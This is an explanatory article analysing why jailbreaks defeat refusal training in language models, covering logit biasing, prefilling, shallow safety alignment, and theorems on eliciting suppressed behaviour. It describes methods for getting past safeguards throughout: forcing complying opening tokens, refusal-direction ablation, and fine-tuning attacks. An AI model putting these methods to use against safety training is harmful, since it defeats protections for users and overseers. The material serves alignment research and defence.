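# What changing a language model's output probabilities shows about why jailbreaks succeed

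## How a model chooses its next token, and where one can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a trained model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks work through the wording of the prompt, but researchers have also bypassed refusal without changing the prompt, by altering the probabilities of the model's next words or by writing the first few words of its answer. The success of such small changes to the output may help explain how refusal works and why prompt jailbreaks defeat it, though how much it explains depends on how a model produces text.

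### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model responds to a message. The software joins the user's message to any standing instructions from the developer, splits the result into tokens, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The network passes these lists through its layers and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, until the model produces an end-of-response token. This process is called autoregressive generation because each new token becomes part of the input for the next one.

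The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the usual design, each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update of the list x at position i as two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

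The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (a small neural network) processes each position separately. Attention at position i covers only positions 1 to i, so what the model computes over a prompt cannot depend on the response that follows.

After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

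P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a harmful request can only be one that begins a refusal, one that begins to comply, or one that does neither. The last column of the table gives the probabilities after someone adds 3 to the logit of the complying token.

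| First token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability with 3 added to "comply" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 5 | 148.4 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| comply | 2 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| other | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The probability columns add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b. The odds are the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else, which under softmax is exp(zᵢ) over the sum of the other exponentials. The addition multiplies the numerator by e^b and leaves the denominator unchanged. Here b is 3 and e³ is about 20, so the odds of complying rise from 0.049 to 0.98. The probability itself grows only about elevenfold, because all the probabilities must still sum to 1. The other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so "refuse" remains 55 times as likely as "other".

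Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Many studies of refusal therefore track the compliance–refusal margin, which is the compliance logit minus the refusal logit. In the table, the margin starts at −3 and the addition brings it to 0. Subtracting 3 from the "refuse" logit instead would also bring the margin to 0, but the probabilities would be 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The margin is therefore a useful but incomplete summary of the distribution.

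Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution (at 2, the example gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10), and one below 1 sharpens it. The decoding method affects what an intervention can do. Under greedy decoding, adding less than 3 to the logit for "comply" changes the probabilities but not the text.

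### Refusal training, jailbreaks and how researchers score them

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Both later stages include refusals. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the training data pairs an instruction to explain how to obtain someone's social security number with a polite refusal. Training on pairs of responses raises the probability of the better one and lowers the probability of the worse one, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. The result is an aligned model, which has the same architecture as the base model but different weights.

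The resulting refusals are often formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. This regularity makes it reasonable to represent a refusal as one "refuse" token, at least for models of that generation, though doing so is still a simplification. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, say that OpenAI's chat models were traditionally trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and argue that this choice suits some requests badly. For example, a biology question may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model that gives the general answer has neither refused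 nor fully complied, and its first token may reveal little about what kind of response will follow.

Some jailbreaks rephrase a request or place it in a story or role-play, and others append text found by an optimisation procedure. Attackers with access to the weights can retrain the model on a few harmful examples. Those who control the decoding software can change how it picks tokens or supply the opening of the response, which is called prefilling.

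The standard score for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response judged harmful. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. When there is no attack, they call this share the harmfulness rate, and they measured 68.6% for the base Llama-2-7B and 0% for the aligned version.

A measured attack success rate depends on how accurately the judge labels responses. Some researchers search responses for stock refusal phrases and count the rest as successes. Arditi and colleagues point out that this catches memorised refusals without checking whether the remaining text is harmful or coherent, so they run a separate classifier for harm. Classifiers also make mistakes, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how these bias the score. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is the judge's true positive rate times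 α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). For example, if a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, an attack that works 2% of the time would seem to work nearly 12% of the time. If the judge errs more often on one model's style of answer than on another's, two equally safe models will get different scores.

A further measure compares whole probability distributions. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

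D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q makes unlikely. In the three-token example, the divergence of the altered distribution from the original is 0.85, while that of the original from the altered is 0.50, so the order has to be stated. The measure is useful for comparing two models on the same text, one token position at a time. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models this way and found the divergence concentrated in the first few response tokens, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

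### Three places to intervene

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for controlling a model's text by whether they act on the prompt, the weights (through training), the activations or the logits. If the weights are fixed, one can still intervene on the prompt, the activations or the output distribution.

Changing the prompt's tokens changes their embeddings, the activations from that point onward, and the resulting logits. A prompt jailbreak can therefore succeed in several ways. It might disguise the request so that the network doesn't represent it as harmful. It might leave that representation intact but disrupt the process that turns it into a refusal, or it might make a cooperative opening the more probable continuation.

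In an activation intervention, a researcher edits a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, without changing the prompt. The edit changes the outputs of later layers, the logits at the same step and, through attention, the computation at later positions. Arditi and colleagues, for example, stopped chat models from refusing by erasing a single "refusal direction" from their activations. This requires access to the network's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally give.

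An output-probability intervention comes last, after the network has computed its logits. It has many harmless uses, such as controlling reading level. An and colleagues measured which words are typical of a given level, such as elementary, and at each step added a constant to the logits of the most typical words among those to which the model already gave high probability. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model this way, a judge model placed 84.5% of the resulting texts at the intended level, compared with 37.1% when they used prompting. The rule about odds also applies to such groups of tokens. Adding b to the logit of every token in a group multiplies the group's odds by e^b.

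OpenAI documents a similar control in its API, with values from −100 to 100. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, which makes the token almost certain to be chosen. Fixing a token outright is the limit of increasing its bias, and prefilling fixes several opening tokens in a row. Biasing and prefilling differ in degree, and the same causal analysis covers both.

Changing the output probabilities at step t doesn't affect the activations at that step, because the network has already computed them. It affects only which token the software picks. If the software picks a different token than it otherwise would have, that token's embedding enters at the next position, and later activations differ only because of that token. Otherwise, the rest of the response is unaffected. Nothing in the network records the intervention, so an opening that a researcher fixed leads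 to the same later activations and probabilities as the same opening drawn by chance.

The activations over the prompt also stay exactly the same, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) stresses that, under prefilling, whatever the network computed about the request's harmfulness before the response began remains exactly the same when the model complies. Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt do change those activations, which is the main reason to be cautious about treating prefilling as a stand-in for jailbreaks in general.

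Different causes can produce the same output probabilities. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a paper on hidden steering in commercial AI systems, Camargo (2026) proves that adding suitable values to the logits can turn a model's next-token distribution into any other distribution over the same possible tokens. If P is the original distribution and Q is the target, adding ln(Q(i)/P(i)) to the logit of each token i makes the softmax return Q. Camargo's concern is that an outside auditor cannot tell a biased model from an unbiased model with a bias added afterwards. The same problem applies to refusal. In the table above, adding 3 to one logit made complying as likely as refusing. A reworded prompt could produce the same three probabilities through different activations, and nobody looking at the probabilities alone could tell which had happened.

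### A two-step example

A small model of a response makes the difficulty concrete. Let the response have two steps, an opening and a continuation. For some harmful request, the aligned model opens with a refusal with probability 0.95 and with compliance with probability 0.05. Harmful text follows a refusing start with probability 0.01 and a complying start with probability 0.90. The total probability of harmful text is

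0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0095 + 0.045 = 0.0545

Only one response in twenty begins by complying, but those responses account for more than four fifths of the harmful text. Fixing the first token to one that complies raises the total probability of harmful text to 0.90, without changing the weights, the prompt or anything the network computed about the prompt. The model already had a 0.90 probability of continuing a complying start with harmful text, but this rarely showed because most responses began with a refusal.

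This shows that controlling the opening is one sufficient way to produce harmful text, and that whatever the network computes about the request is not enough to stop that text once the opening is in place. But an output intervention can alter only the first of the three numbers in the example, while a prompt jailbreak can alter all three because it changes the activations that produce them. The table adds two invented jailbreaks that each raise the probability of harmful text to about one half.

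| Case | Refusing start | Harm after refusing start | Harm after complying start | Harmful text overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0545 |
| First token fixed to comply | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Jailbreak A | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Jailbreak B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Jailbreak A changes how the response opens, as prefilling does. Jailbreak B instead changes what follows the opening, so that the model declines and then supplies the material anyway, perhaps as part of a story. Both have the same attack success rate. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) criticize this measure in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* because one "success" label can cover a refusal signal that appeared briefly and faded, one that came too late, and one that never appeared.

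The most direct way to test whether ordinary prompt jailbreaks work the same way as output interventions would be to measure the probabilities of the opening tokens with the jailbreak prompt in place. Jailbreak A changes these probabilities, while Jailbreak B does not. A stronger test would keep the jailbreak prompt but fix the first token to *refuse*. Under Jailbreak A, the probability of harmful text would drop from 0.50 to 0.01, which would show that the shifted opening is necessary for the attack as well as sufficient. Under Jailbreak B, it would drop only from 0.50 to 0.48.

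Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and a model may switch between complying and refusing partway through. Some openings neither comply nor refuse, as when a roleplay prompt draws out a line of dialogue, and then judging refusal by the first token alone will mislead. The figure of 0.90 may also be irrelevant to some jailbreaks. In the example, the model starts to comply without intervention 5% of the time. A well-defended model might do so once in a million responses, so forcing a complying start would put it in a situation it would almost never reach by itself. How it behaves there would still be a fact about the model, but it might not help explain a jailbreak that never puts the model there.

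Even when a jailbreak clearly works like Jailbreak A, the opening of the response may shift either because the network no longer represents the request as harmful or because it does but refusal fails to follow. Both give the same output probabilities, so by Camargo's argument those probabilities cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires experiments on the activations while the jailbreak is in place. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports such experiments, which edit the activations at the tokens that open the model's turn, before it has produced any response. One edit adds back the difference that the roleplay framing made, to test whether refusal returns. Another removes the component that separates harmful from harmless requests when there is no roleplay, to test whether refusal falls.

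## Where aligned and base models differ in their output probabilities, and why

In the two-step example, fixing the first token worked only because harmful text followed a complying start with a high probability, 0.90. Safety training could lower that probability. To test whether it does, researchers feed the same harmful answer, one token at a time, to an aligned model and its base model, and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token. If the two models agree from some position onward, safety training has left the behaviour after that point roughly unchanged from pretraining.

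### Divergence along a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues made this comparison in 2024. For each of the 330 harmful instructions that they had used to count stock refusals, they obtained a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k of the answer y to a request x, they computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model,

D( P_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

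where the dot stands for every possible next token. Both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B showed the concentration in the first few tokens that gave shallow safety alignment its name.

Both models read a harmful answer that another model wrote, so the value at position 20 measures how much the two models' predictions differ after 19 tokens of that answer. A low value means that the aligned model would continue the answer much as the base model would. These values don't measure how the models differ on the later tokens of an ordinary refusal.

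Qi and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. This is effectively the extreme case of the two-step example.

Divergence between the aligned and base models can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety training. Twenty tokens into a detailed answer, the preceding text limits what can come next, so any two competent models will tend to agree. The decline is evidence about safety training only to the extent that it is steeper on harmful text than on harmless text, and establishing this requires comparing the models on harmless answers too.

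Qi and colleagues found a similar unevenness when they undid the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The training loss, gradient size and divergence from the original aligned model were all largest at the first few positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

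The loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training example. An aligned model gives a complying opening very little probability, and at p = 0.001 the loss is 6.9. A token later in the answer with p = 0.5 has a loss of only 0.7. The early tokens therefore dominate the first updates, and six updates may have been enough because little besides the opening had to change. The pattern by itself is only a correlation, since the same updates also altered later positions. But Qi and colleagues prevented most of the damage with a training penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, which suggests that the early shifts caused the damage.

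### Measurements on newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, released in 2023 and early 2024. It found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions, falling to about 0.5 at later ones. In natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.8 when the aligned model is certain of a token to which the base model gives 17%, and 0.5 when the base model gives that token 61%. The divergence still declines in the newer model, but it remains well above zero at later positions.

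They also make the missing comparison with harmless text, though with a cruder measure. At each position, they counted "base-favoured" tokens, those with a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. On harmful requests with an opening meant to bypass refusal, the count fell from 45 over the first three positions to 35 from the sixteenth onward. On harmless requests it fell from 30 to 25, so some of the decline is unrelated to safety. The gap between harmful and harmless requests also shrank, from 15 to 10, so part of the decline may be specific to safety. These counts compare the Llama-3.1 base model with the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so they mix the effect of alignment with differences between the two releases.

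Other work confirms that alignment strongly affects the probabilities of the first token. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's output probabilities at the first step. Its average accuracy was 0.68 on the base Gemma-7B and 0.94 on the aligned version. The base model's scores ranged from 0 on one test set to 1 on another. On aligned models from the next two Gemma generations, accuracy was 0.95 and 0.96. The first-token signal has therefore not weakened in newer models, although a measurement at one position cannot show how quickly the signal fades along the response.

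Two studies from late 2026 found different patterns in models that were trained differently. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B chat models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. It compared each trained model with the same chat model before this training, given the same instructions. Their output probabilities differed throughout the assessment, differed most near the decision, and grew closer during the reply. The largest change had therefore moved to where the model now decides whether to comply, and the probabilities after that point again changed little.

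A large divergence does not necessarily reflect a change in safety. In the same study, both versions differed sharply from the chat model run without the special instructions, from the first token onward. The untrained version differed this much only because its instructions made it write in another format.

*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a larger departure from the shallow pattern in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. After safety training that rewards the reasoning, the KL divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer on safety data, but very low on general data. A change in format or style is therefore unlikely to explain the divergence. The result does not establish that the changed outputs would withstand an attack, because KL divergence measures only how much two distributions differ, not whether the difference is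 protective.

Shallow safety alignment thus appears to be a common result of ordinary refusal training, and one that other training can shift or reduce. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these comparisons all have fewer than ten billion parameters. Computing the divergence requires the full next-token distributions of both the aligned and the base model. Developers of closed models do not release these, so outside researchers cannot check whether the largest current assistants share the pattern.

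### Why training might favour the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of training examples in which a response begins by complying and then refuses. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate responses written by people, who do not naturally write the first half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes responses that the model generates itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a complying opening, so training almost never penalizes what follows one.

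Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the mathematics of training to explain why training a model to refuse mostly changes its predictions for the opening of a refusal. Text tends to continue as it began, so a base model given the first words of a refusal will usually go on refusing. Training on the later tokens therefore changes the model little.

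Under their definition, a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of responses if, for every response and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the response's next token a probability above 1 − ε. Taken literally, every finite response satisfies this, because t_c can be placed at its end. The definition is informative only if t_c comes after just a few tokens, and the argument depends on t_c coming that early for both refusals and harmful answers.

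The softmax Jacobian is a table that records how much each output probability changes in response to a small change in each logit. The entry for a token's own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the entry for a pair of different tokens is −pᵢpⱼ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measures the table's overall size. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, all four entries have size p(1 − p), so the norm is 2p(1 − p). The norm is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but about 0.02 at p = 0.99, so a small change to the logits hardly changes the probabilities when the model is nearly certain.

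| Probability p of the response's next token | Jacobian norm, 2p(1 − p) | Lyu and colleagues' bound, √(2ε) with ε = 1 − p | Size of loss gradient on that token's logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any vocabulary size, the Jacobian's squared norm is below 2ε whenever one token has a probability above 1 − ε. The Jacobian's eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares, which equals the squared norm, is at most their sum. Their sum is 1 − Σpᵢ², which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)² and therefore less than 2ε.

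By the chain rule, the sensitivity of a probability to the weights is the Jacobian multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. If a constant C limits the sensitivity of the logits, then after position t_c the sensitivity of the probabilities is below C√(2ε). The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so differentiating it divides by that probability, which exceeds 1 − ε. Each token after t_c therefore contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the training gradient.

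Because the first update barely moves the late probabilities, they remain close to 1 afterwards, with a slightly larger ε, and the same bound applies to the next update. Repeating this step K times proves the theorem that the aligned model's late distributions end up within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on pairs of better and worse responses. It requires smoothness conditions and a learning rate small enough to limit the total change in the weights.

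### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They computed the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each successive token of these responses. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, as the argument predicts, but then levelled off at around 0.5. They acknowledge that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, but add that 0.5 is high for a single exact token in open-ended prose, where many wordings are possible.

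That is a fair point about language, but it does not repair the proof. At ε = 0.5, the bound on the Jacobian's norm is 1, which excludes nothing because no softmax distribution has a Jacobian with a norm above 0.5. The same is true whenever the probability is below 0.875. The table's second row is the least favourable case for the theorem, since probabilities respond most to a change in the logits when two options each have a probability of 0.5.

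The loss gradient gives a better idea of how much the measured confidence could explain. Its size on the logit of the token being trained is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. The late probabilities average 0.5, so the late gradient also averages 0.5, regardless of how the individual probabilities vary. The early gradient cannot exceed 1, so the base model's confidence can make the early signal per token at most twice as strong as the late one. If the late probabilities had been 0.99, as the idealised assumption would allow, the early signal could have been up to 100 times as strong.

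The length of refusals weakens the argument further. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote runs to 325 tokens. Its first five tokens can contribute at most 5 in total to the sizes of these gradients. If each of the other 320 tokens has a probability of 0.5, together they contribute 160. They would not all push the weights in the same direction, but the bound does not guarantee that they cancel.

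How much of the observed concentration the soft version leaves unexplained depends on how steep we take the concentration to be. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits, so a twofold difference in gradient could become a fourfold difference in divergence. The soft version could therefore account for nearly all of the fall from 1.8 to 0.5 in Llama 3.1, which is a factor of 3.6. This would require the base model to give a refusal's opening almost no probability. It would also require each position's logits to move in proportion to their own gradient, which is unlikely because all positions share the same weights. A twofold difference in gradient could not explain late positions that scarcely change at all.

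The theorem's limit on the size of the update is also a problem. It keeps late positions stable partly by restricting how far the weights may move in total, which constrains the early positions too. With a starting ε of 0.01, a tolerance of 0.1 for late changes, and the same constant C throughout the response, no position's distribution can move by more than about 0.16 in Euclidean distance. In the two-token case, raising the probability of refusal from 0.05 to 0.95 is a move of 1.27. Training that satisfied the theorem would therefore change the weights too little to teach the model to refuse, unless the logits at early positions were far more sensitive to the weights. Lyu and colleagues do not derive such a difference. They assume that training on the opening succeeds and prove only that the distributions at later positions change little.

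Their intuition holds even when the base model is not nearly certain of the next token. Averaged over the training data, the gradient on a token's logit equals the model's probability for that token minus the share of examples that use it. Suppose that, after a certain refusing start, half of the training refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and that the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example then produces a gradient of size 0.5 on each word's logit, but the signs differ between the two halves of the data, so the average is zero. The base model already continues refusals as the training data does, so it has nothing to learn at that position. The average gradient is large at the first token, where the base model seldom begins a refusal but the training examples always do.

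This matching argument fits Qi and colleagues' finding that base models mostly produce safe text when given the start of a refusal. But it explains why the later parts of *refusals* stay unchanged, whereas Qi and colleagues measured divergence along *harmful answers*. For supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the lack of harmful answers in the training data is enough to explain their measurements, because no loss term applies to those contexts, however confident the base model is.

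In DPO, the rejected response in each pair can be a harmful answer, and all of its tokens enter the loss. DPO also favours changes to the opening because of how it weights each pair's gradient. The weight starts at one half and shrinks as the model comes to prefer the better response more strongly than the base model did. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer's first tokens counts towards that preference just as much as lowering the probability of later ones, so gains at the opening reduce the pressure to change the rest of the answer.

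Autoregressive consistency is best at explaining why a response continues in the same direction once it is under way. Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting harmful text partway through a refusal often makes the rest of the response harmful, so the tendency to continue is not confined to the opening.

### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues explain the same pattern differently. They argue that the model still has something to learn from later tokens, but doesn't finish learning it because the training signal weakens along the response. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they argue dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the computation at early positions receives gradient from many more loss terms than the computation at late positions.

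The first reason is doubtful for a transformer. Every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects a token directly to any earlier one, so the gradient from a late token's loss does not have to pass through a longer chain to reach the weights. The second reason is true of activations, but the same weights process every position, so a weak gradient through the activations at position 200 does not imply a weak gradient from the loss at position 200. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient from each position's loss, which is the right quantity to measure, but their evidence is mainly about output distributions.

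Qi and colleagues plotted gradients by token position and found them larger at the start. But they were fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers, and the low probability that model gives to complying openings is enough to explain the result. A direct test of Bach and colleagues' account would measure the gradients while a base model learns to refuse, and compare early and late tokens that have the same probability. If the late tokens still gave smaller gradients, position itself would affect gradient size.

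A count of base-favoured tokens cannot show whether learning is finished or unfinished. Any two different distributions over the same vocabulary must contain such tokens, because each adds up to 1, so a higher probability for some tokens means a lower probability for others. A harmful token also becomes base-favoured when safety training successfully lowers its probability. Bach and colleagues found that the most frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests a broad change in style at least as much as a failure to suppress harm.

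One of their results suggests that alignment training also has a useful effect beyond the opening of a response. When they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two, most short prefilling attacks on Llama 3.1 failed. They made this adjustment at each step. The aligned model's distributions at later positions are close to the base model's, but the remaining difference evidently favours refusal, and amplifying it is enough to bring refusal back.

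The accounts predict different effects of further training. If the training signal is merely weak at later tokens, then training longer on the same refusals, or giving their later tokens more weight, should deepen alignment. If the base model already continues refusals correctly, these changes should make little difference, and only new kinds of example would help, such as refusals that follow a harmful start. Qi and colleagues and Bach and colleagues have both deepened alignment by further training, but both used harmful answers. The missing-examples explanation predicts that this would work, so their success does not show that the original training signal had decayed.

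### Behaviour that is suppressed but not removed

All these explanations concern where training acts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result. If training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, then under certain conditions some prompt will always bring the behaviour back.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

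P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Alignment makes α small. But α is the weight before the model reads anything, and a prompt changes it. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. If the KL divergence between P₋ and P₊ is more than β per sentence on text typical of P₋, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds of P₋ over P₊ by about e^β on average. Mathematically, this is the same as adding β to a logit, except that it affects a whole mode of behaviour and accumulates with every sentence.

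The theorem states how long the prompt has to be. Suppose that the ill-behaved component's expected score never rises above some negative number γ. Then there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. With α at one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 3.5 sentences. With α at one in a trillion, it comes to 6.3. Making the behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

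The theorem's demanding conditions are that P₋ must stay bad after *every* possible prompt and must stay distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. The assumption that the model is a mixture of the two rules out little, since any distribution can be split into two parts and a softmax never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. A model that produces one bad sentence in a million at random, regardless of what came before, shows why the other conditions matter. No prompt can make its bad behaviour more likely, and the theorem does not apply to it because it has no component that persists in behaving badly. The result therefore covers suppressed behaviour only when that behaviour is coherent enough to form something like a persona, which the right context can bring out.

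Whether real models contain such components is an empirical question, but nobody can extract them to check. Wolf and colleagues therefore used a stand-in for P₋, a copy of Llama-2 13B Chat fine-tuned to show the unwanted side of a trait such as agreeableness. As the ordinary chat model was given more text typical of that copy, its output distribution approached the copy's. From the initial rate of this change, they estimated that about three sentences should be enough to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the model's behaviour did change at a similar length. The experiments fit the theory, but they tested expressed traits and opinions, and refusal of harmful requests may not work the same way.

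Wolf and colleagues also found that the estimated β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, which would make it easier to elicit, though they leave the question open. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a separate limit, which is how well any training algorithm could align a given base model under a given reward. A model could reach that optimum and still contain the kind of rare component that Wolf and colleagues describe.

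Wolf and colleagues' theorem conditions on all preceding text, whether a user wrote it or someone fixed it at the start of the response. In either case, a complying opening counts as evidence for the ill-behaved component. But the theorem also requires the well-behaved and ill-behaved components to stay distinguishable, and shallow alignment can violate this condition. If even the well-behaved component continues a harmful opening as the base model would, the two components give nearly the same probabilities to everything that follows. Both then continue the harmful answer, so a shallowly aligned model can fail after a few tokens without any gradual build-up of evidence. The theorem matters more for models with deeper alignment, in which the well-behaved component would still refuse after a harmful opening, but a longer context might shift the model's output towards the ill-behaved component.

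## Experiments that change or fix the model's output

If safety training mainly changes how a response begins, someone who controls the beginning should be able to undo most of the training's effect. The KL comparisons make this plausible, but small differences at each position can add up over hundreds of tokens, so only an experiment can show what the model would write. Researchers have intervened in three ways that control different amounts of the output.

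The smallest intervention changes only the sampling settings. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, describes experiments on open models in which different settings raised the attack success rate from 9% to more than 95%. The weights, the prompt and the logits that the model computes for any given text stay the same, so the harmful responses must already have had some probability. But because the settings apply at every token, these experiments cannot show where in the response the change mattered.

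A more forceful intervention reweights the model's next-token probabilities or combines them with another model's. Lin and colleagues report that this can also make a model comply with harmful requests. The intervention changes the distribution from which the software picks each token, but not the weights, the prompt or the activations for any given text. If another model supplies some of the probabilities, some of the harmful content may also come from that model.

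Prefilling is the cleanest of the three designs because it fixes only the opening tokens. The model generates every later token from its own distribution under its usual settings, so any change in the later text is an effect of the opening.

### Refusal openings on base models

Qi and colleagues ran the experiment in reverse by fixing the start of base models' responses to a few words of refusal. This cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for base Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for base Gemma-7B, depending on the wording of the refusal.

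Small differences in wording had large effects. Llama-2 gave harmful answers 14.4% of the time after "I apologize", but only 2.1% of the time after "I apologize, but I cannot". The opening seems to work by making some continuations much more natural than others. An answer can still follow an apology, but little except a refusal fits after the longer phrase. The opening cannot be activating a mechanism created by safety training, because these models never had safety training.

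Pretraining alone can therefore explain much of what an aligned model does after it starts to refuse, and safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by teaching the model the first few words of a refusal. It may do somewhat more than that, since the aligned versions of both models gave no harmful answers after any of the refusal openings, while base Llama-2 still gave them in up to one in six cases.

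A base model may produce this result through a tendency to finish a refusal once it has begun, without recognising the request as harmful. After the same opening, it would probably decline to give a cake recipe as well. Repeating the experiment with harmless requests would show how much of the effect comes from this tendency.

### Fixing the start of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues also set the first k tokens of an aligned model's response to those of an existing harmful answer to the same instruction, then let the model continue. As k increased, the share of harmful responses rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The model had already processed the request, but this often did not stop it from giving a harmful answer.

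Lyu and colleagues tested longer fixed openings on a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. The attack success rate was 75.3% with 25 fixed tokens and 84.3% with 100, so most of the effect comes from the first 25 tokens.

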